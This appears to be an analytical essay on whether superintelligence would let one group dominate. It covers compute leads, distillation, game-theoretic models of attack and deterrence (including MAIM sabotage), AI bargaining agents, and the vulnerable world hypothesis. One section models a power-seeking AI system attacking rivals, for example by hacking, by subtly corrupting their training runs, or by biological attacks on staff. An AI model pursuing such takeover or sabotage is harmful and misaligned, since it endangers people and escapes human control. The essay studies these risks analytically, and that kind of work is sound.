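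Smaller companies seem unlikely to close the gap through invention. Scarcity pushes them towards efficient designs, but richer companies can hire more of the best researchers and test more ideas. Copying the leaders helps more. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But the leaders also copy their followers, especially those that publish everything.

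Training on a rival's output, which people loosely call distillation, gives followers the clearest advantage. It takes little data, as around four billion tokens (pieces of words) were enough to distil the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. However, the copies perform worse. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while a distilled model of nearly the same size scored 72.6% and a very small one scored 28.9%. Epoch guesses that distillation can make up for having several times less computing power than a rival, but probably not ten times less.

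Whether followers can keep up also depends on the leader selling access. Leaders have had good commercial reasons to sell it, which is part of the reason followers have kept up. A company that kept its best model for its own use would lose revenue, but rivals could no longer learn from the model's answers.

Stealing the leader's weights could erase its lead in model quality, because the thief would have the current model at once, without a training run. But the thief would still lack the leader's hardware. With a tenth of the chips, it could run only about a tenth as many copies at the same speed, and it would have to steal again to get the next model.

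### When AI does the research

AI systems that do AI research could widen the gap even if nobody's share of the hardware changed. Suppose such systems double a company's pace of research once they reach a certain level, and the leader reaches it four months before the follower. In those four months the leader does work that would have taken eight months at the old pace. When the follower gets the same boost, it is still four months behind, but the gap in progress is twice as large, which is equivalent to halving *T* in the earlier table.

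The follower might also get a smaller boost from AI help with research. A company with ten times the computing power can run ten times as many AI researchers and let them do more experiments. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gains from such help were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected them to become so within a few years.

Experiments would limit the gains, however. If AI made half of the research work ten times faster but didn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for training runs to finish, research overall would go only about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI researchers could at most double the pace unless they found ways to run fewer or smaller experiments. This bottleneck is real, since most of the computing budget at AI companies already goes on experiments, and it favours the company with the most hardware.

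A company may have machines do a large share of its research without pulling far ahead of its rivals. Its lead depends more on how much sooner its next model arrives, and on whether rivals get the same speed-up while they are still close.

### From a lead to dominance

A group with a lead gains power over its rivals only when it uses that lead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model of this step. Their attacker is the first power-seeking AI system, acting for itself, but the timing would work the same way for a company or state directing one. Let *A* be the time the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack that permanently disables a rival, and *D* the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. If the rival is behind by a time *L*, the leader wins when *A* < *L* + *D*.

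With a four-month lag and a one-month defence, an attack succeeds if it takes less than five months. If attack and defence take equally long, any lag is enough. In one of the paper's examples, if the units are taken as days, the lag averages 60 days, an attack 6 and a defence 3, and the leader is almost certain to win. In another, the lag averages 15 days, an attack 30 and a defence 3, and the leader wins about 0.3% of the time. Whether one group would pull ahead depends almost entirely on these times, which nobody has measured.

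The inequality also understates defenders' chances, because it assumes they start to prepare only once their own advanced system is ready. Real companies and governments already protect their networks, and they could use weaker AI to find and repair flaws before a superintelligence existed. If they started preparing earlier by a time *H*, the condition would become *A* < *L* + *D* − *H*. Three months of early work would cut the five-month window to two months.

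Whether such a fast attack is possible depends on the method. Hacking a rival's computers looks quickest. The leader could delete the rival's models, or corrupt their training so subtly that the rival's engineers would blame their own mistakes. A biological attack on a rival's staff might take weeks or months to prepare in secret. Using money or politics to stop rivals looks too slow if the lead is only a few months, because elections are years apart and a company would need a vast income to buy up the world's chips or hire away every competitor's staff. Among people, intelligence is only loosely related to power, but a superintelligence might be much better at using its intelligence to gain power.

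The leader would also have to defeat everyone. If it had an independent 90% chance of beating each of five rivals, it would have a 59% chance of beating them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that an AI system unsure whether it was really ahead would have more reason to defend itself than to attack. Rivals could also act together. Four followers, each half as capable as the leader, would together be twice as capable if their capabilities added up. But capabilities don't always add up, since four average chess players working together don't play as well as a grandmaster. And the four would have little chance against a leader 256 times as capable as each of them.

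Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree with Bostrom about whether accelerating growth matters. In Bostrom's example, it turns a six-month lead into a decisive one. In the simple version of the attack model, it makes no difference, because the speed of takeoff (the climb to the point where a system can attack or defend) cancels out of the inequality. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that this result depends on assuming each attack is certain to succeed or certain to fail, whatever the two sides' relative strength. Bostrom's view is more convincing, because a leader whose systems had become nine times as capable could probably prepare an attack faster, which would reduce *A*, and would be more likely to get through a defence that had stopped weaker attackers.

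### Growing without an attack

One group could also become dominant by growing faster than the others for years. If two companies started with equal resources, and one doubled them every 12 months and the other every 15, the first would have twice as much after five years and four times as much after ten. In the past, such growth has slowed because large firms and empires became hard to manage, as they filled up with officials who passed on poor information and pursued their own interests.

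Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI would weaken this brake. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among the people on the spot. A shopkeeper, for example, knows which customers will accept a substitute and which lorry is leaving half empty. AI can turn more of this knowledge into data that a head office can collect, and can process far more data than human managers could.

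They express the second effect as a condition. Suppose a head office oversees *N* local managers but can process information about only *K* of them. Let λ be how much more valuable each manager's effort becomes when the centre coordinates it, and α the share of that effort's value that a manager can realise alone. Central ownership is certain to produce more if managers are alike and

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

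Suppose there are 100 managers and α is 0.2. If the head office can handle ten of them, coordination has to make their efforts about twelve times as valuable. If AI lets it handle all 100, 1.2 times as valuable is enough.

Their early evidence comes largely from shops. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to tell each branch when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked all its stores to head office by satellite from 1987. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and jobs fell from about half to a third. Information technology was only one cause of that decline, and these chains had nothing like modern AI.

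Central management within a company also doesn't mean that only one company will survive. Walmart has competitors despite its central management, and two superintelligent firms could likewise each be tightly run and compete with each other. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local even in an economy run by machines, because signals take time to travel and unexpected events need quick responses. Still, their argument implies that a singleton would be easier to run, which removes one reason to think that growth must eventually stop short of one.

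### Keeping the field level

Governments could keep holders comparable by slowing the leader or by helping the rest. The yearly limit on capability growth that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested in 2023 would slow the leader. If it lengthened the doubling time for capability from one month to one year, a four-month lead would shrink from a factor of 16 to a factor of 1.26. The limit would have to cover systems that companies use internally, because limiting only public releases would hide the lead without reducing it.

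Public computing would help followers do useful research, but a programme the size of Europe's would not produce an equal rival to the leading companies. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for a handful of "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. That would be a lot for a university or a start-up, but Epoch AI expects single data centres at the leading companies to cost tens of billions of dollars and hold millions of chips.

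Competition law could stop a leader from buying its closest followers, or separate a company that makes models from one that owns the data centres its rivals need. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also mention rules that let customers take their data elsewhere and make different firms' systems work together, which would make it easier to leave a dominant company. But enforcement is slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not order remedies until September 2025. Leads in the AI race last months, so rules that block a merger or an exclusive chip contract in advance seem more promising than lawsuits afterwards.

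Helping followers catch up has a drawback that slowing the leader does not. Having more projects near the frontier shortens the lag between leader and followers, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that it also makes it harder for everyone to agree not to build dangerous systems, or to find and disable any that are built anyway. People who want nobody to build a superintelligence would therefore object to a large public computing programme even if it prevented a monopoly. They would have less reason to object to public funding for repairing software flaws, which would give every potential target more time to defend itself.

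## Could the groups keep the peace without a common ruler?

Even if governments managed to keep several holders about equally strong, no authority could enforce a bargain between holders in different states. Economists and political scientists have long studied rivals in this position, mostly with armies and territory in mind, and many think peace can last without a common ruler. Peace is more likely to last if fighting harder brings little extra reward and the balance of power changes slowly, but superintelligence could threaten both conditions.

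### When anarchy is stable

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer modelled rivals who seize and defend resources under anarchy. His examples include struggles between states, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, gold miners facing claim jumpers, and elephant seals fighting over mates. "Anarchy is not chaos", he wrote, because such rivals can settle into a stable pattern in which each holds something and none gains by fighting harder.

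Hirshleifer described fighting with a contest function. If two sides put efforts *F*₁ and *F*₂ into fighting, the first side's share of the resources is

*p*₁ = *F*₁^*m* / (*F*₁^*m* + *F*₂^*m*).

The exponent *m* measures how decisive fighting is. A side that fights twice as hard as its rival gets 59% of the resources if *m* is 0.5, 67% if it is 1 and 89% if it is 3. According to Hirshleifer, anarchy is stable only if returns to fighting diminish strongly, which means a low *m*, and each party's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

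Suppose *N* equal parties compete for a fixed stock of land, energy and chips. Each spends a fraction *f* of its holdings on fighting and uses the rest for production. A party that wins more can also fight more, so any two parties' holdings end up in the ratio (*f*₁/*f*₂)^(*m*/(1 − *m*)). If one party raises *f* by 1%, it wins about *m*(*N* − 1)/((1 − *m*)*N*)% more resources, but the part of each resource left for production shrinks by about *f*/(1 − *f*)%. The parties stop raising *f* when these are equal, which happens at

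*f* = *m*(*N* − 1)/(*N* − *m*).

| Decisiveness *m* | Share spent on fighting, 2 parties | 5 parties | 10 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% | 21% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 44% | 47% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 71% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 88% | 89% |

Adding parties increases the share of resources wasted on fighting, but decisiveness (*m*) matters more. With *m* at 0.5, going from two parties to ten raises the share from a third to 47%, whereas two parties with *m* at 0.9 already waste 82%. As *m* approaches 1, the share approaches 100%. A higher *m* also magnifies small differences between parties. With *m* at 0.9, a party that devotes a 10% larger share of its resources to fighting than its rival ends up with 2.4 times as many resources. With *m* at 1 or above, each gain enables a larger one until a single party owns the whole stock and anarchy has turned into a singleton.

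The effect of adding more parties depends on what they can seize. If each party's resources are safe but others can seize everything it produces, two parties with an *m* of 0.5 still spend a third of their resources on fighting, but ten spend 82%. Skaperdas (2002) concluded in *Warlord Competition* that competition by force typically makes people poorer, whereas competition between ordinary firms typically makes them richer. Ten AI companies competing for customers under one government may therefore be good, while ten armed holders with no government above them may be bad.

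The model probably exaggerates how much groups would spend on fighting. Military spending has recently taken about 2.5% of the world's output, which in the model would imply an *m* below 0.05. Either fighting between today's states is much less decisive than in these examples, or something the model leaves out, such as trade or nuclear weapons, holds states back.

The second condition limits how many holders can survive. With ten parties and an *m* of 0.5, each holds a tenth of the resources and uses 53% of that for production, or 5.3% of the total. If each party needs 6% of the total to pay for the next generation of chips and training runs, some of the ten must fall behind. At most eight parties could each produce enough.

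### Would superintelligence make fighting more decisive?

It could raise *m* by making captured resources easier to use. An army that captures a city today has to govern people who may refuse to work for it, and the most skilled may flee. A state that captured a rival's data centres and automated factories intact could load its own software and perhaps put them to work within days, which would help it win the next fight. Cyberweapons could have a similar effect. If most of a rival's computers share a flaw, a state that finds it slightly before the rival does might disable nearly all of them.

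Nuclear weapons would also lower *m*, because a state that has them can destroy its conqueror's cities even after losing every battle over computers. Its rivals therefore gain little from winning those battles. Data centres are easy to wreck and hard to capture intact, which would lower *m* further. Backups in many places would make a surprise attack even less rewarding.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make the AI industry resilient enough to deter AI-fuelled conflict. They draw on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, such as the missile submarine, which made it very hard for either superpower to disarm the other in a first strike. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive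 war.

### Attacking before it is too late

Hirshleifer's parties fight or arm but never negotiate. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a peaceful division that both would prefer to fighting. According to the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), one reason governments still fail to agree on such a division is that they bluff about their strength. Another is the *commitment problem*: a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it later. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traced many wars to large, rapid shifts in power.

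In a simple example, states A and B dispute something worth 100 a year for two years. If they fight now, each loses 10 to the fighting and the winner keeps the prize for both years. A is stronger today and would win with probability 0.7, so war is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to A and 50 to B. A peaceful division that gave A 140 and B 60 would be better for both.

But B's AI programme is about to overtake A's. Next year A would have only a 0.1 probability of winning a war, and fighting would gain it nothing (0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0), so B would have no reason to give it anything. If A waits, it can get at most the whole 100 this year. B would promise another 40 next year to avoid a war, but it could break that promise without penalty, so A attacks now.

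A slower shift would keep the peace. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, fighting next year would still be worth 40 to A. B would then have to give A that much, which would make waiting worthwhile for A. Heavier losses from war would also help. If each side lost 50 by fighting, whoever won, attacking now would be worth only 90 to A, less than it could get by waiting.

History has examples of both outcomes. In July 1914, some German generals wanted war partly because they expected Russia to be too strong by about 1917. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb, but they held back, and China tested one in October 1964. Even with the bomb, China remained far weaker than the United States. In the accelerating race described earlier, though, the leader went from twice to nine times its follower's capability in three and a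 half months, which is less time than most arms-control talks take.

Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between leading AI powers, particularly the United States and China, will intensify as they approach AGI. The commitment problem would arise if one government expected to decline sharply and believed that an attack could prevent it, even if neither government was reckless or hated the other.

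Disarmament has limits too. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They can save money by limiting their military competition, but only up to a point Fearon calls the war constraint. If one state kept only a handful of missiles, for example, the other might be tempted to destroy them all in one strike.

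States often keep agreements because they will need each other again. Suppose two states each earn 3 a year by cooperating. If one cheats, it earns 5 in the first year, but both earn only 1 a year after that. The cheater gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later year, so a state that cares about the future would do better to cooperate. But if cheating produced a decisive strategic advantage, the victim could never retaliate. A state that cared more about the future would then be more tempted to cheat, because the benefits of winning would last.

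### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang assume that states would try to stop a rival from pulling decisively ahead. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would make those efforts more limited and predictable. A state that saw a rival trying to build a superintelligence would begin with covert sabotage. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. If every state expected this response, none would try to build a superintelligence.

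*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that such projects are easy targets. Frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. The main red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy. Unlike nuclear deterrence, deterrence by sabotage would not require a force that could survive an attack and strike back, because the sabotage would come before the rival succeeded. The sabotage might work even if nobody could prove who was responsible.

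They compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China has hundreds. An American president would have to think much harder before bombing a Chinese data centre, and Chinese leaders would know that.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Let *G* be the gain from finishing the project, *q* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *L* anything the state loses beyond the project itself. Trying is worthwhile if (1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*. If *L* is zero, any chance of success justifies trying. If *G* is 100 and sabotage works nine times in ten, *L* must exceed about 11 to deter the state. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state determined to race would also have to spend heavily to protect its project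 and would risk further escalation, so *L* is unlikely to be zero.

David Abecassis doubts that *q* could be that high. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he argues that sabotage would probably delay AI projects without stopping them. Developers can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, and AI chips are spread among many operators with different hardware. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. He concludes that MAIM would need to threaten wider punishment, which would carry a much greater risk of war.

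Delay could still help, because the commitment problem depends on how fast power shifts. In the two-year example, A would have no reason to attack if sabotage kept A's chance of winning next year above 0.4. Slower progress would also give diplomats more time, but somebody might still finish a superintelligence, so delay alone wouldn't be enough for people who want nobody to build one.

The red line is harder to defend. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether states could see a rival's progress well enough. Abecassis adds that AI systems take over research gradually, so there may be no single day on which a project crosses the line. He also argues that the proposal is circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they may not know when to make the threat.

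Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague line can deter. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. However, everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas a laboratory could secretly hand its research to machines. Hendrycks and Khoja also say most projections have the final stage taking months to years, but Abecassis thinks it could go too quickly for rivals to respond.

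Peter Wildeford wrote the critique *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and Oscar Delaney also question whether one state could get far enough ahead to dominate, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. If they are right, there is less need for sabotage. But a government that wrongly believed its rival was about to dominate might still attack.

MAIM also conflicts with the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend, because it works only while AI projects remain vulnerable. Its supporters want states to avoid protecting projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Protection makes peace safer if no lead can become decisive, but if one can, it also shields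 the project most likely to end the balance of power.

Abecassis would set the limit earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. These are much easier to monitor than a model's abilities, and an agreement could stop dangerous development well before anyone was close to winning, but everyone would wait longer for AI's benefits.

### Bargaining through AI agents

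Seb Krier, who leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind, is more hopeful. His personal essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap. Bargaining is usually expensive because people have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce the result. Krier thinks AI agents could do most of this for almost nothing.

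For example, suppose a factory would gain $1 million from extra emissions that would do $60 of harm to each of 10,000 residents, or $600,000 in total. If the residents have a right to clean air, any total payment between $600,000 and $1 million would leave both sides better off. But if reaching an agreement with each resident costs $50, the total of $500,000 exceeds the $400,000 there is to gain. If agents cut that cost to a few cents a person, the deal becomes worthwhile. In one of Krier's own examples, a family's agent sets a higher price for driving down their street because their child has asthma. A delivery lorry's agent receives only the price, and either pays the residents or takes another route.

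Some evidence suggests that AI can help people agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI system draft joint statements for groups in Britain discussing political questions. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time. But the participants were fellow citizens who were not armed against one another and had little to gain by lying about what they wanted.

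Private bargaining can fail when people have a reason to lie. Suppose a developer needs every homeowner on a street to agree to a new building. Krier proposes that each owner privately enter the lowest price they would accept, and that software combine these into one offer that pays everyone the same amount. The owner with the highest price could still raise everyone's payment by exaggerating, though Krier says nobody would gain from doing so. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what something is worth to them, no voluntary procedure can generally guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Bargaining between states has a similar problem when they conceal their strength, and negotiating faster would not make them reveal it.

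Krier's other remedy is to tax people on the prices they claim, so that someone who values a house at $10 million to block a project pays tax on $10 million. This would discourage exaggeration, but somebody would have to collect the tax.

Krier's system would keep a state to handle property rights, contract law, criminal justice and constitutional rights. If a delivery company promises to pay a clean-air fee and then refuses, a court has to make it pay. He also excludes catastrophic risks, since a terrorist who wants to release a pathogen isn't trying to make a deal. Agents would act for their users within the limits set first by the law and then by the company that supplied them.

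Richer parties might also have better agents. Krier replies that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and that governments could give poorer people vouchers for agents or a basic allowance of computing power. The phone comparison isn't very reassuring, because an agent with more computing power can search longer for arguments and for the other side's weaknesses. A holder could also keep its best system for its own negotiations and sell customers a weaker one.

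Still, the residents in the factory example might lose less from having a mediocre agent than from lacking the right to clean air. If they had that right, a mediocre agent might get them $610,000 when a better one would have got $800,000, but they would still gain from the deal. If the factory had the right to pollute, it would do so, pay nothing and leave them $600,000 worse off. Krier accepts that people must decide through politics who starts with which rights, and notes that a poor farmer may sell such a right cheaply because he needs the cash.

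Rival states have no shared constitution to set their starting positions. Each begins with what it could hold by force, and Fearon's 2018 model reflects this by letting arms affect how states resolve their disputes. Bargaining agents might help rivals reach agreements in seconds, but each state would still have a reason to arm to get better terms. Krier says only that such agents might one day help with disputes between states.

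Even within a state, Krier's system faces a commitment problem described by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Rulers cannot credibly promise not to use their power against citizens later, because nobody can enforce a contract against them. Krier hopes that automatic audits and public records of agents' deals would make theft by officials harder to hide. This could help where voters or judges can still punish officials, but publicity alone would do little to restrain a ruler whose machines already kept him secure.

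A reader of the essay pointed out that some friction is useful. When job applications took effort to write, an application showed real interest. Now AI lets people send tailored CVs by the hundred, though AI interviewers may help employers cope. Diplomacy may have the same problem, because a government's AI agents could send a million friendly messages with almost no effort. Its peaceful intentions are easier to believe when it gives something up, such as by withdrawing troops or opening a laboratory.

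### Could AI make promises binding?

In the two-year example, B could have avoided war by proving that it would pay A 40 next year. One way to do this is to pay in advance into an escrow account, which holds the money until it is due. Krier suggests automated escrow for small contracts, where a court can deal with anyone who tampers with it. States would need an escrow account that even a superintelligent B could not break into, and it would have to hold something A would still value after B became dominant.

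The groups might also keep the peace by acting through software that they can all read. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who each submit a program that can read the other's program before it acts. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player would normally gain by betraying the other. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and betrays otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then betray them.

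States could try something similar by letting rivals examine the AI systems that control their weapons. But researchers cannot yet reliably tell from a model's weights what it will do in every situation. A state could also show its rival one system and use another, or replace the approved system later. Cryptography might let a state prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model, but rivals would still need some form of inspection to check for a second model in a secret data centre.

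B could make its promise much harder to break by giving a system the power to carry it out and giving up its own ability to override that system. A would then have to trust the system rather than B's future leaders. But both states would be in serious danger if the system misunderstood the agreement or had aims of its own. B would also have given up some of the control that makes it a holder.

B might find it easier to prevent the shift in power that makes its promise worthless. If B gave A a copy of its new system and enough chips to run it, A's chance of winning next year might stay above 0.4, and A would no longer have a reason to attack. B would have to give up its lead, but it might prefer that to a war it believes it has a 0.7 chance of losing. But A could then use or alter its copy as it liked, and so could anyone who stole it from A.

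## How much harm could one user do if defenders had the same systems?

Deterrence and bargaining work only on parties with something to lose. If someone shares, steals or publishes a powerful system, a copy could reach a person who has nothing to lose or who wants everyone to die. Advocates of wide distribution reply that such people are rare and that everyone else would have the same systems for defense.

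### Easy nukes

The best-known argument that "rare" may not be rare enough is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, after reading that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

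Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because he would have had to explain the danger to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the dismissed students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. In Bostrom's optimistic version, once a few cities had been destroyed, states might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot for having banned materials. In his pessimistic version, factions would have fought civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody could build one.

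Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, which today would be more than 1.2 billion, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

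The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop a person or small group from doing something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. No institution reliably solves global coordination problems when states' vital security is at stake. And human motives vary so much that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. A country with a strong government still has the first feature, because its police mostly respond after a crime has happened. Three companies under one government may therefore avoid anarchy among themselves while their customers remain a danger.

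A more destructive weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people could build one small, bulky nuclear bomb in a year. If the same team could make a biological agent in a year that would kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. Both Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, and al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

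Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. The general remedy he considers, constant surveillance of everyone combined with effective global governance, would create dangers of its own.

### A million users

Suppose *N* people can each use a system capable of causing a catastrophe, and each person causes one in a given year with probability *p*. If they act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In the table, *p* is one in ten million.

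| Users | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years | Time until the risk reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 6,900 years |
| 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 69 years |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 63% | 7 years |
| 10 million | 63% | 99.995% | 8 months |

With a billion users, *p* would have to be no higher than one in a hundred billion to keep the yearly risk at 1%.

*p* depends on more than malice, because a user who wants a catastrophe also has to attempt it, get past any safeguards, make the weapon work and beat the defence. If defenders stopped 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the yearly risk from a million users would fall from 9.5% to about 0.1%. But going from a thousand users to a million multiplies the risk by about a thousand, so defenders would have to stop 99.9% of those attacks to keep the risk at its thousand-user level.

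The physician John Sotos, in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), used the same formula to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. He calls the number of people or groups able to end civilisation *E*, and each one's yearly chance of doing it *P*. Half of all civilisations with the same *E* and *P* would end within about 0.7/(*EP*) years. He puts *E* at roughly two for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. With *E* at two, *P* must be below about 0.00035 for a civilisation to have a better-than-even chance of lasting a thousand years.

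Biotechnology could make *E* much larger. Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. Very few of these 180,000 people could make a dangerous organism today, but he uses them as a rough guide to how many could use a new technique if somebody discovered one. If *E* rose to 10,000 and *P* were one in ten million, the risk would reach 1% in about ten years. If *E* rose to 180,000, the risk would reach 50% in about 39 years.

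Sotos was generalising an earlier model by Cooper, who gave each of ten billion people a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of releasing an agent that kills about half of humanity. Cooper found that humanity would last 8,000 years on average. Taken literally, his numbers imply about a thousand attacks in the first year, which would almost at once reduce the population to a few hundred thousand. Attacks would then be rare enough for births to keep up with the deaths, and humanity would spend most of the 8,000 years as this small population.

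### What the formula leaves out

People don't act independently, because a war or a new ideology can make many of them dangerous at the same time, and one attack can give others the idea. Suppose *p* is zero in nine years out of ten and ten times its usual level in the tenth. A million users then cause at least one catastrophe in 6.3% of years on average, compared with 9.5% if *p* never changes. The average number of catastrophes is the same, but more of them happen close together, when hospitals and police are already overwhelmed.

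Nobody knows *p* either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that defences work perfectly and *p* is zero, and a 50% chance that *p* is two in ten million. The average *p* is still one in ten million, but the risk from a million users over ten years falls from 63% to 43%. Ten peaceful years would raise the chance that the defences work from 50% to 88%.

Sotos says that variation in *P* makes a civilisation's prospects worse, which is true if the variation is between people. Suppose one user in ten million is certain to attack and the others never would. The average *P* is again one in ten million, but with ten million users a catastrophe in the first year is certain, instead of 63% likely. But arresting that one user would end the danger.

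The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the apocalyptic residual has no fixed membership, just as the richest 1% doesn't, and that politics affects who joins it. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. He concludes that harsh surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to catch. A novel is weak evidence for this, but if he is right, *p* depends partly on how a government tries to reduce it.

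The number of users may not stay constant either. With a thousand users and *p* at one in ten million, the cumulative chance of catastrophe would reach 50% in about 6,900 years. If the number of users doubled every year, it would reach 50% in about 12 years.

### Is there a black ball?

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), doubts that the danger is growing. He had not seen a data series showing that guns, germs, planes and hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, as people often say. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. The researcher Anders Sandberg likewise found no strong trend. He estimated that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal per dollar, and noted that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

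Kelly's claim is more plausible than it sounds. The co-pilot who deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner in 2015 killed the 149 other people on board, but an arsonist in a packed theatre might have killed as many in 1800. Sandberg's explanation is less reassuring when applied to superintelligence, because the system could do much of the support team's work. The trend stayed flat over two thousand years in which every large weapon needed many willing people, so it is weak evidence of how much harm one person could do without them.

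Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad policy. Bostrom looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government and says almost nothing about its drawbacks, because he thinks people already know them. Hanson thinks there may be unfamiliar drawbacks too. It is very hard to compare an unlikely disaster that stronger government would prevent with one that it would cause.

The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the danger more seriously in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), though he objects to parts of the argument. He calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis, and says he implicitly believed it for most of his life. The two views differ on whether there are "recipes for ruin", instructions for immense destruction that are simple and cheap to follow. Nobody can settle this by experiment in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever invent.

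To illustrate how a recipe could stay hidden, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was, since carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once they understood the chemistry, one person might be able to set the whole surface alight. Nielsen admits he has made only basic checks of the chemistry. Still, the example shows why a long safe history is weak evidence of future safety if people lacked only the knowledge to cause a disaster.

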